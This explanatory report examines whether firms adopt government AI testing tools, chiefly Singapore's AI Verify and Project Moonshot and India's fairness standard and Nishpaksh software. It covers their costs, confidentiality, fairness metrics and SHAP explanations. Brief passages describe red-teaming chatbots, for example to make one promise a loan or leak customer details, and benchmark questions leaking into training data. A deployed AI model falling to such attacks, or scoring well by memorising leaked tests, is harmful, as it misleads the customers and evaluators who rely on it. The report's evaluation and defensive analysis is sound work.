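# Whether firms adopt government-backed AI testing tools: cost, access and commercial confidentiality

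## Government testing tools and what it means for a firm to adopt one

Government-backed AI testing tools are software packages, questionnaires and testing services that a public body builds, funds or runs, and that firms can use free or below cost. Singapore, India, Britain, the European Union and the United States all offer some. The tools belong to the field of AI assurance, a term that comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. In one of the guide's hypothetical cases, a growing company screens job applicants with software it built itself, and an outside auditor finds that the software favours people from a certain area. This could matter a good deal, because an address can stand in for ethnicity or age. The auditor reports the finding and helps the developers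 fix the software.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from auditing, though many people would call assurance an audit. An audit examines what a system does, usually after release and to find fault. Assurance also examines how people built the system, starts earlier, and aims to improve it. On this definition, audits are a large part of assurance.

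### Why governments give the tools away

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* in 2021. The report starts from the problem that buyers and others who must rely on an AI system often lack the information or specialist knowledge to verify claims about it. Economists call this a market for lemons, after bad used cars that look like good ones.

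Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, simulated a small market for AI systems in an experiment. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any information about quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants a single figure, each system's accuracy, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even with full disclosure, though, participants handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. These were individuals in a simulation, and a firm with a purchasing department may behave differently, but the result suggests that one credible figure on quality is useful.

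In the textbook account, which Erlei and colleagues recount, if quality is verifiable and disclosure costs nothing, good sellers reveal their quality and buyers assume the worst of anyone who doesn't. Neither condition holds for AI, because tests cost money and buyers can't easily tell a hard test from one designed to make the product look good. A free tool that everybody uses is an attempt to fix both problems.

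Cost matters most to small firms. Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations that build or use AI lack the resources to design their own assurance process. Buying a certificate can also be too expensive. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a precedent from cybersecurity, where certification under one international scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the price.

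A common test also makes results comparable. The British introduction to assurance says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". If two consultants each test a different product with their own method, both may find real problems, but a buyer still won't know which product is better.

### The forms a tool can take

The tools differ most in who runs the test, and that largely settles how much a firm has to reveal.

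| Form | Who runs the test | What the firm reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The firm, on its own machines | Nothing, unless it publishes the result | AI Verify (Singapore), Inspect (Britain) |
| Self-assessment questionnaire | The firm's own staff | Its answers, if it shares them | AI Management Essentials (Britain) |
| Paired third-party testing | An outside testing company | Access to the product, on agreed terms | Global AI Assurance Sandbox (Singapore) |
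| Subsidised facility | The facility's staff, with the firm | The product, and often some data | The European Union's testing facilities |
| Government test | Government evaluators | Access to the model, sometimes before release | Testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in Britain and the United States |

Third-party testing means testing by an organisation that neither built nor deployed the system. Unlike the other tools, a questionnaire doesn't examine the model at all. CDEI describes one that Canada requires its own government departments to complete. It has 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, and the answers determine the system's impact level. They can show whether anyone has thought about a problem, but not whether the model has it.

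### Five conditions, and a small lender

A hypothetical lender has forty staff, two of them data analysts. The analysts have built a credit model that estimates an applicant's chance of default from their application, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. The lender also wants a chatbot on its website that runs on another company's large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. The lender is therefore a developer of the credit model, which it built, and a deployer of the LLM, which it only uses. Somebody at the firm has heard of a free government testing tool. Whether the lender adopts it probably depends on cost, accessibility, technical soundness, coverage and commercial confidentiality.

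A free licence doesn't cover the costs of setup and continuous testing. If an analyst needs three weeks to install the tool, prepare the data and interpret the output, the lender has used about a thirtieth of its yearly analyst time. Continuous testing costs much more. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluation programme cost $7,806 a month in pay for human raters, excluding the engineers who acted on the findings. The firm was receiving 428 fewer escalated complaints a month than its earlier pattern implied. Assuming each complaint cost $100, the programme covered the raters' pay if it caused about 18% of that drop. At $25 per complaint, it had to have caused most of the drop. Nobody had measured what a complaint cost, and the lender would have to make similar guesses.

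Computing is the third part. The credit model needs very little, since a laptop can score thousands of old applications in minutes. Language models need more, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, need the most. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, costs between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. Simple question-and-answer tests are easier to shrink. Researchers have cut the computing for one large set by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. But the lender needs to know how often its own chatbot will mislead a customer, which a ranking doesn't measure.

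Accessibility covers the skills a tool requires, the work of setting it up, and the language of its instructions and test questions. The best evidence comes from fairness toolkits, which are free packages, mostly from companies and universities, that measure bias in a model. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) collects interview studies in which practitioners asked for toolkits that fit their daily work and teach the underlying concepts. The lender's analysts can presumably run a script, but choosing between several definitions of fairness is harder, and a list of definitions with no explanation won't help them.

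Technical soundness is whether a test measures what it says it measures, with a known margin of error. Suppose the lender tries its model on 1,000 past applications, 900 from one group of customers and 100 from another, and the model approves 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The tool reports a gap of ten points. The usual 95% margin of error on that gap is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 900 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.103,

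or about ten points either way. The true gap could be nothing, or it could be twenty points. A tool that prints "10" and stops there has told the lender very little. And a precise figure can still be the wrong one, because approval rates alone don't reveal whether the model turned away people who would have repaid. This isn't a fussy worry. The UK government's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which looks after the country's measurement standards, planned a November launch for a centre that will work on the problem; NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying its uncertainty.

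One run is weak evidence of an agent's performance. Hugging Face cites a case where an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the measure was consistency over eight runs. Running the test eight times gives sounder evidence but costs eight times as much.

Coverage is the range of models and applications that a tool can test. A package for language models can't test the credit model, which outputs a probability rather than text, and a bias package for tables of applicants can't test the chatbot's replies. Test results can also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for cases where a firm tests one set-up and then changes the instructions, filters or tools around the model. If the lender tests in January and lowers its cut-off in March, the January result no longer describes the system in use.

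Commercial confidentiality, the last condition, means keeping the firm's models, data, prompts and test results from competitors, the public and, where the firm wishes, the government. A rival could copy our lender's model, applicants could learn to game it, and the loan records contain other people's financial details. A bad fairness result might be the most sensitive item. According to the UK government's roadmap, firms under assessment do withhold information for such reasons, and some also fear sharing more than the tester needs because nobody has told them what that is.

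### How much a tester can see, and what the tester hides

How much a firm exposes depends on the kind of access it grants. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes grey-box access, which falls between the two, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documents and code.

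A black-box tester could send the lender's model pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and compare the answers, while a white-box tester could work out how the model uses postcodes. For this lender, the training data may be the most revealing, because a model that learned from biased loan officers will tend to repeat their decisions.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss too much, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out an advantage of black-box tests, which is that they don't depend on a model's design, so one standard procedure can serve many systems as long as their inputs and outputs have the same form. It treats black-box access as a minimum, so the two papers disagree less than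 they seem to. Still, a government that wants one tool for thousands of firms has a strong reason to stay near that minimum, even though the test will be weaker, and firms that dislike opening their models will be happy with that.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they can end up in the model's training data, by accident or otherwise, and the model's next score then measures how well it remembers them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models that one team examined. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a tester who queries a company's model over the internet sends every question to that company in plain text.

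One option is to give both the model and the questions to a third party, as *TRUCE* (2024) describes, but both sides then have to trust it. Another is a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint and approves the code, then one sends in the model and the other the questions, and only the agreed results come out. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried this with an old model and a public biology dataset, so neither had anything to lose. Trask and colleagues went further and ran a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on prompts that no model had ever processed. The secrecy had gaps because the testers could not inspect all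 of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. The main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, which would be difficult for a lender with two analysts.

If the lender runs the testing software itself, it avoids all this because its model and data stay in-house. But if the test material is public, the lender can tune its model until it passes, so a pass may not convince a sceptical buyer.

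### What counts as adoption

Adoption here means that a firm repeatedly uses a tool in its own decisions. Published figures usually count something easier to measure. A firm might join the tool's membership body, download the software, try it once, build it into routine work, or publish a result, and a headline number could refer to any of these.

A membership count measures how many firms wanted to be associated with the project. Some will be keen users, but others want contacts in government, and the lender could pay its dues for years without opening the software. Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they can overstate or understate it. If the lender's systems automatically download a fresh copy every night, that one firm accounts for 365 downloads a year, while a big bank that saves the package once to an internal server and shares it among fifty teams accounts for one. Catalogue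 entries are even weaker evidence. The page for Inspect in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, OECD's *Inspect*, lists no use cases, which may only mean that nobody filled in the form.

A trial is better evidence of adoption, because the firm must have set up the tool and found something to test. But a trial doesn't show whether the firm would use the tool again without a government team's help, or if it had to pay for it itself.

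Routine use is the level that matters, but outsiders can't see it and mostly learn about it by asking. For the lender, it would mean running the test every time the analysts retrain the model and holding back any version that fails. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed software practitioners about fairness toolkits and measured the intention to use a toolkit separately from actual use. Intention depended mainly on whether people expected the toolkit to work, and habit predicted both intention and use. Ease of use was also tested but was not among the main drivers. The study left out price because the toolkits are mostly free, so it doesn't show how staff time affects adoption. It also describes individuals, who don't always decide for their firms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies, finds that practitioners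 have been working such toolkits into daily operations since 2023. Its examples include IBM's toolkit for explaining model outputs, so the finding may not apply to government tools.

Published results are the easiest evidence of adoption to check, but also the most selective, because firms prefer to publish good news. A firm can also publish after a single trial and never test again, while a lender that tests every month may have sound commercial reasons not to disclose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AI developers sometimes don't name the outside evaluators they have used. A short list of published results is therefore poor evidence that few firms use a tool.

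## AI Verify, Singapore's free toolkit for firms to test their own models

AI Verify is a free software toolkit that firms use to test whether their own AI models are fair, robust and explainable. It comes with a checklist about how the firm built the model and who oversees it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Personal Data Protection Commission developed both. AI Verify is among the least intrusive government tools, because the firm does the testing in-house and doesn't have to show anyone the result.

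### From a trial version to a foundation

Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, launched AI Verify at Davos in May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", with just enough features for early users to try it and comment. Ten companies, including Google, DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines and the hiring software company X0PA, had already "tested and/or provided feedback", according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). It isn't clear how many of the ten had run it.

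In June 2023 IMDA published the code on GitHub and set up a non-profit, the AI Verify Foundation, to develop it further. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) names seven "premier members" that steer the project: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the investment firm Temasek. This isn't ideal, because it gives large technology companies a say in how a government tool tests products like theirs.

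Technology companies supplied much of the software in AI Verify. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the 2023 toolkit packaged fairness software from IBM and Microsoft, robustness software from IBM and explanation software from Salesforce. All of it was already free. Singapore added a single installation, a common interface and a report that a manager can read, which are especially useful to a firm with two analysts.

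### Testing a credit model, step by step

To try the toolkit, the small lender with the credit model would need a computer that runs Ubuntu 22.04, a version of the Linux operating system, with more than four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 10 GB of free disk space, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*. An analyst would install Docker, a program that runs other software in a self-contained package, then download one configuration file and start the toolkit with one command. The toolkit would open in a browser, at an address on the analyst's own machine.

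Next the analyst loads the trained model file and a set of test data. The toolkit also needs the "ground truth", in this case a record of who actually repaid, and some tests need a background sample representative of the lender's applicants. One data file can serve all three purposes if it has the right contents. The guide's worked example uses credit data and a simple credit model, so this lender closely matches the intended user.

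However, the ground truth covers only people who received loans, because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The test therefore leaves those applicants out, and no software can supply the missing outcomes.

The analyst then runs the tests, either in the browser portal or by typing commands. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes what the tests measure. For fairness, the toolkit compares eight rates of right and wrong predictions between groups. The lender might look first at the false positive rate, the share of good payers whom the model flags as likely defaulters. If the model flags 10% of good payers in one group and 20% in another, the lender would turn away reliable customers from the second group twice as often. The portal has a "fairness tree", a series of questions that helps the analyst choose which of the eight rates to use.

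To test robustness, the toolkit searches for small changes to the applications that would flip the model's decision, and compares the model's accuracy before and after the changes. For images, it applies effects such as blur. For explainability, it offers three methods of estimating how much each input, such as income or postcode, influences the predictions.

Firms can complete the checklist before or after the tests. Version 2.0 of the toolkit has 85 criteria in 11 checklists, on subjects from data governance to human oversight. Many concern paperwork. For example, one check in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is for an in-house policy on what to tell consumers about the AI system, and the evidence is the policy document. A firm could pass such a check without following the policy. Still, firms must justify any step they skip, according to Data Protection Report,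 so it is awkward to leave a whole subject blank.

To produce the report, the analyst chooses a template, selects the model, test results and completed checklists, and prints the page the toolkit generates.

Completing the checklist probably costs a firm more than running the tests. If each of the 85 criteria takes an hour, including finding the right document, the checklist takes one person more than two working weeks. The software and computing cost very little by comparison.

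In normal use, nothing leaves the lender's machines unless the lender tests a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests to another program. According to the AI Verify Foundation, version 2.0 also accepts these models, and if another company hosts the model, the toolkit sends the test records to that company. The report stays with the lender unless the lender shares it.

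AI Verify runs only black-box tests, even though the analyst loads the whole model file. Because the lender runs the toolkit itself, the tests could also examine the model's internals without exposing them to anyone else. The toolkit presumably uses only black-box tests because they work on many kinds of model.

The toolkit covers the most common kinds of model that predict a category or a number from tables or images, including regression models, decision trees and neural networks. But the software versions it supports are old. The quick start guide names early 2023 releases of scikit-learn, TensorFlow and XGBoost, which many analysts use to build such models. A model saved with a newer release may not load, and fixing that could easily take longer than the test.

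### Language models and Project Moonshot

The AI Verify Foundation stated in a June 2023 leaflet that the toolkit "cannot test generative AI/LLMs". An early user that wanted to test a human-resources chatbot encountered this limit.

AI Verify tests supervised-learning models, which learn from examples that each have a known correct answer, and it measures how often the model gives that answer. A credit model, for example, predicts either default or repayment, and the lender's records show which one happened. This method doesn't work for the lender's chatbot, which can answer a question about early repayment in many acceptable ways, so a person or another program has to judge its replies. The lender also has no model file to load into AI Verify, because the LLM runs on another company's servers.

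Project Moonshot is Singapore's separate toolkit for language models. IMDA and the Foundation released it as an open trial on 31 May 2024 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot*, 2024). It connects to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another large provider once the user enters an API key, a password for the provider's service. A firm writes a short piece of code to connect its own application, such as the lender's chatbot with its instructions and filters. Testing the whole application is more useful than testing the model alone, because customers talk to the application.

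Moonshot then tests in two ways. One is benchmarks, which the AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot* compares to exam questions. A "recipe" combines a set of questions with a measure for scoring the answers, and a "cookbook" is a collection of recipes on a theme. According to the Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024), some of the questions come from HELM and BIG-bench, two large academic collections. Others cover Tamil or medicine, and firms can add their own.

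Some recipes turn the score into a coarse letter grade. In an early version, the recipe for toxic language gives an A for any score from 0 to 19 and an E for 80 to 100, where a lower score means less toxic text. If the score is the percentage of toxic replies, a bank would be unhappy with a chatbot that scored 19, even though the questions are meant to provoke. The raw results include every question and reply, and the bank would learn more from reading fifty of those than from the grade.

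The other way is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs. A person can type hostile prompts and send them to several applications at once, or "attack modules" can generate the prompts automatically. The lender might try to make its chatbot promise a loan or reveal another customer's details. Automated attacks take little effort to repeat, but a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a determined customer may think of a prompt that the module didn't generate.

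Moonshot exposes more to outsiders than AI Verify does. The software runs on the firm's machines, but if the LLM is on a provider's servers, every test prompt goes there. This hardly matters for the lender's confidentiality, since the provider already handles its customers' questions. The bigger concern is the quality of the test. The provider may have trained its model on the standard benchmarks, which are public, so questions the lender writes itself are better evidence, at least until the provider has seen them.

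The AI Verify Foundation still offers both toolkits, though parts of them are out of date. IMDA updated the checklist in May 2025 to cover generative AI, and the Foundation's framework page now lists 106 checks, while the documentation for AI Verify 2.0 still lists 85. The new software for completing the checklist handles only generative AI, so a lender that wants to apply the current checks to its credit model would apparently have to fill in a spreadsheet.

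Moonshot has been more active. ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists the original package at version 0.7.6, still labelled "beta" and last changed on 3 February 2026. IMDA's *moonshot-cicd* describes a finished version that now exists alongside it. This version fits into the automatic checks that a firm's software goes through before release, so the firm can repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. The tests cover four risks from IMDA's Starter Kit, a guide to testing LLM applications: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

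IMDA built the first batch of these tests for applications that take a question and return an answer. That describes the lender's chatbot but not an agent that books travel or edits code, and many firms were using agents by 2026. A firm can write its own tests for agents, but the free tool then saves it little work.

### Shapley values and the World Privacy Forum's review

One of AI Verify's three explanation methods is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive exPlanations. It adapts a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly between players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and the difference between one prediction and the average prediction as the winnings.

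Say the lender's model uses only income and postcode. The average applicant has a predicted default risk of 10%, and one particular applicant gets 30%, so there are 20 points to explain. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the prediction moves. For an input that it hasn't yet revealed, it substitutes values from other applicants and averages the results. Suppose income alone moves the prediction to 16% and postcode alone moves it to 22%. The order then makes a difference:

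| Order | Points from income | Points from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 6 | 14 |
| Postcode first | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 13 |

The averages are the Shapley values. In general, for a model with *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where *S* runs over every set of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

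The method works on any model, and its values always add up to the gap that needs explaining, but it can easily mislead. Suppose the lender's data also has a column for the nearest branch, which carries the same information as the postcode, and the model relies on the two equally. The postcode's 13 points are now split between the two columns, about 6.5 each, and income tops the list with about 7. A firm could cause this by accident or on purpose, making location look like a less important reason for refusals even though the model treats applicants exactly as before.

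Substituting values from other applicants can also create people who don't exist, such as a pensioner with a student's income and thirty years of mortgage payments. The model's predictions for such people may be meaningless, but they still count towards the average. The number of combinations also doubles with each added input, passing a million at twenty inputs, so most software estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly.

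*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, collects criticisms of this kind. It also cites a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. Such misunderstanding is probably the more serious problem for a government toolkit meant for people who aren't specialists. SHAP is still a decent way for an analyst to notice that postcode matters and investigate, but it is a poor basis for assuring a regulator that postcode has no effect.

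Kaye and Dixon's review found that 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics, a figure the UK government later cited. They examined more than 30 tools and related documents from governments and international bodies, and 18 met their definition of a governance tool. Seven of those 18, or just under 39%, included at least one of three techniques that the research literature had criticised: the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, and fairness measures built on the American "four-fifths rule".

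Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies treat a group's selection rate in hiring as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule is a rough screen for employers, and some software also applies it to loans and other decisions. A lender that approves 60% of one group and 50% of another would pass, since 50 is 83% of 60, even though the gap might be worth investigating.

AI Verify is among the seven because of SHAP and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which includes one technique based on the rule. But a tool qualified if its documents merely mentioned one of the methods, and India's entry is a policy paper that does little more than that. The OECD's whole catalogue of tools counts as one. Kaye and Dixon worked from documents, published research and interviews, and didn't run AI Verify on a model to check its results. Their review is good evidence that governments were recommending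 contested methods without much warning, but it provides little evidence about how often the tools do harm.

The feature list for AI Verify 2.0 still includes SHAP but no longer includes AI Fairness 360, and none of the toolkit's eight fairness measures is the four-fifths ratio. Version 2.0 also added fairness tests from Veritas, a project of Singapore's central bank. Kaye and Dixon had criticised a Veritas guidance document for referring to both SHAP and the four-fifths rule.

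### Whether a firm can choose flattering claims

A firm that runs its own test may arrange a favourable result, and AI Verify leaves plenty of room for this. The toolkit sets no ethical standard and has no pass mark. According to the ministry, it checks the developer's own claims about a system, and the developer decides what to claim. The developer also supplies the test data, and can run the toolkit repeatedly and share only the best report.

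Even an honest firm has a lot of freedom in choosing the fairness measure. A lender might have 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, with 100 future defaulters in group A and 300 in group B. If its model flags 70% of the defaulters and 10% of the good payers in both groups, the false positive rates are identical and the lender can report perfect parity. But in group A the model flags 70 defaulters and 90 good payers, so 56% of the people it flags would have repaid. In group B it flags 210 defaulters and 70 good payers, so the figure is 25%. The toolkit also offers this second measure, called false discovery rate parity, and it shows a gap of 31 points. Both results are correct, and an imperfect model generally can't equalise every measure when groups default at different rates. A firm with eight measures to choose from can therefore often find one that looks good.

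The ministry argued that self-testing respects firms' commercial needs while giving them a common basis for declaring results. This argument has some merit. The standard template fixes which tests and checks belong in a report, so a reader who knows the template can spot a missing one. Outside auditors can also run the free toolkit, and the Foundation lists them among the toolkit's intended users. Self-testing was probably the only realistic way to get models tested in 2022, since hardly any firm would have handed its model to an outsider for a government trial.

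A self-run test works well for a lender that wants to know whether its own model is unfair, since it gains nothing by fooling itself. A bank thinking of buying the model has much less reason to trust the results, because it can't see any tests the lender ran but didn't share. Singapore seems to have reached a similar view. It has since paired firms with outside testers, first in a pilot and then in a permanent sandbox, and the AI Verify Foundation now accredits testing companies.

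### Who uses the toolkits

The AI Verify Foundation had more than 50 general members at its launch in June 2023 and more than 60 by the time Kaye and Dixon finished their review that year, and it has added more since. In the Foundation's *What our general members say*, members mostly give reasons for joining and rarely mention running the software. Amdocs, a software company, promises to build the toolkit into its services. AIGP Health, which works on clinical AI, describes joining as its way of putting accountability into practice. Quite a few members, such as Advai, Armilla and BABL AI, sell AI testing or assessments themselves, so they have an interest in meeting potential customers.

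Testimonials are slightly better evidence. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* quotes Singapore Airlines calling the toolkit "a great starting point" and includes praise from Dell and X0PA. The example report it offers is a dummy, so a buyer who wants to see a real firm's results will have to ask a firm for them.

The best public evidence is the set of case studies in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users*. Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines, X0PA and STRIDES Digital, which predicts when charging points for electric cars will be free, each describe using AI Verify on their own systems. These are real products, and X0PA's hiring software is the sort of system that needs a fairness test. But IBM helps to run the Foundation, and Singapore Airlines and X0PA were already among the ten companies of 2022, so only Dell and STRIDES Digital had neither connection. The Foundation invites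 other users to submit their stories through a form, which has sensible questions about how long testing took and what the firm changed afterwards, but none about whether the firm ran the toolkit again.

Activity on GitHub is consistent with this. Users there can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. The ecosyste.ms index entry *mock-aiverify-apigw* lists 143 stars and 38 forks for the code behind one AI Verify component. Moonshot had 308 stars and 59 forks in February 2026. These are small numbers for a project backed by Google, IBM and Microsoft. They may leave out a lot of use, since a bank's compliance team, for example, can download the software without a GitHub account. At least one copy of Moonshot led to further work by AI Singapore, a national research programme, whose *revised-moonshot* lets users give the tool instructions in ordinary language.

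Some firms may test regularly with AI Verify without saying so. The toolkit sends nothing back to its makers, which makes it easy to adopt but means its adoption is hard to measure. IMDA could still ask firms and publish the answers. Instead, its page *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore*, last updated in March 2026, names eight organisations that have tested AI Verify, all of which were on the list from May 2022.

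## India's fairness and language-model testing tools

India has a national standard for testing whether an AI system is fair, and free software for running the test. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, released the standard on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. The software is called Nishpaksh, Hindi for "impartial". Researchers at IIIT Delhi, a technical university, developed it with government funding and described it in a paper in January 2026.

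A firm can use TEC's voluntary standard to test its own model and keep the result private, as with AI Verify in Singapore. AI Verify has no pass mark, whereas TEC wanted a rating that an outside auditor could confirm. OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI* describes using the standard for both self-assessment and independent audit. Firms outside telecoms can also use it.

### How the standard turns a gap into a score

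*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's three steps. First, the firm answers a questionnaire about where bias could enter, from the training data to the model's design, and the answers determine whether the system is rated high, medium or low risk. This rating helps determine how much test data the firm needs and how large a gap it can accept. Second, the firm chooses fairness measures that suit the system's purpose and sets a threshold for each. Third, it tests the system in various scenarios and compares the outcomes for different groups.

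The rating comes from two formulas that Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, proposed before the standard existed. Avinash Agarwal, the first author of both papers, was a deputy director general at TEC when it consulted on the standard. The first formula gives a Bias Index for each protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex or race that shouldn't affect the decision:

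BIᵢ = √[ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ − M′ⱼ)² / n ],

where *Mᵢⱼ* is the value of fairness measure *j* for attribute *i*, *M′ⱼ* is the value that measure would have in a perfectly fair system, and *n* is the number of measures. The second formula combines the indexes for all *m* attributes into one Fairness Score:

FS = 1 − √[ Σᵢ BIᵢ² / m ].

Say an Indian phone company uses a model to decide who can buy a handset in instalments. It approves 300 of 500 city applicants and 210 of 500 rural ones, so the rates are 60% and 42%. The difference is 18 points, and in a perfectly fair system it would be 0. The ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, and in a perfectly fair system it would be 1. If the company uses these two measures and region is the only protected attribute,

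BI = √[ (0.18² + 0.30²) / 2 ] ≈ 0.25, and FS ≈ 0.75.

The 2022 paper counts a system as fair if it scores between 0.9 and 1, so the phone company, with a ratio of 0.70, fails. Under the standard, firms set thresholds to suit the use, and the paper also allows a wider band where bias matters less. But to pass, the company would need a limit looser than even the American four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum of 0.8 and which the paper cites as an example of a looser limit.

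A single score makes products easy to compare, but it can mislead in both directions. Suppose that exactly 300 of the city applicants and 210 of the rural ones would have paid their instalments, and the model approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes in either group. The 2022 procedure combines the difference and the ratio, which it takes from the training data, with three measures of the model's errors. If the training data show the same 60% and 42%, the score is

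1 − √[ (0.18² + 0.30²) / 5 ] ≈ 0.84,

so a model that predicts perfectly still fails. Some people would welcome this, because they think rural customers should have equal access to phones whatever their payment records. A company that has to cover its losses probably won't.

A biased model can also pass. If the phone company tests six more attributes, such as sex and age, and finds no gap in any of them, the model's score rises from 0.75 to 0.91, even though it treats rural applicants the same as before. The Bias Index for region would still be 0.25, so a buyer should ask to see the index for each attribute.

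The ratio can also dominate the score when favourable outcomes are rare. Agarwal and colleagues tried their method on an insurance dataset where the rates of favourable outcomes for men and women differed by about three percentage points and the error measures were close to zero. Because both rates were low, this small gap produced a ratio of 0.75, which was almost entirely responsible for the score of 0.89. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the data show no significant bias, although the score is just below their own cut-off.

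### From risk survey to report

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) explains why the government paid for new software. The free fairness toolkits from IBM, Microsoft and Google did not calculate the Bias Index or the Fairness Score, and another toolkit might not have been financially viable when free ones already existed.

*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes a browser-based dashboard that takes the user through the three steps. The risk survey covers seven areas, including the data, the model, deployment and human oversight, and rates each from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high). The phone company's staff would consider, for example, how well their training records represent rural customers and whether a person checks the model's refusals. Much of the survey concerns how the firm works. A team that used standard methods without thinking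 about bias gets a medium rating, whatever its model does. Because staff complete the survey themselves, an optimistic team will tend to report less risk.

Next, the user enters the model's type, task and sector, and selects fairness measures and thresholds, which would probably differ between a hospital and a recruiter. The user then loads a table with the true outcomes and each person's sensitive attributes, and the software calculates the model's accuracy and the gaps between groups.

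Nishpaksh also calculates a 95% confidence interval for its results by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the same records. For the phone company, the interval would run from about 12 to 24 points. This is useful because the company can see that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The report contains a summary with the risk category, a table of scores, and the full answers and charts. It follows TEC's certification template, so an auditor can use the same document. Users can save a session and resume it later, which should help when one person has the data and another knows how the firm collected it.

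The software is free, but the data it needs may be hard to get. To compare groups, a firm must know which group each person belongs to. Prakash and colleagues are especially concerned about caste, region and economic background, which other data can reveal indirectly. A phone company has its customers' addresses but presumably not their castes, and many customers would object if it asked.

### A trial on American court records

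Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on COMPAS, a widely studied dataset that records American criminal defendants' age, sex, race and number of earlier offences, and whether they reoffended within two years. They trained three models with logistic regression, a simple method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The "fair" baseline had constraints meant to equalise outcomes between groups, while the "race bias" and "gender bias" models had none.

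| Measure (0 means no gap) | "Fair" baseline | Race bias model | Gender bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in favourable outcomes | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of favourable outcomes, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds: mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
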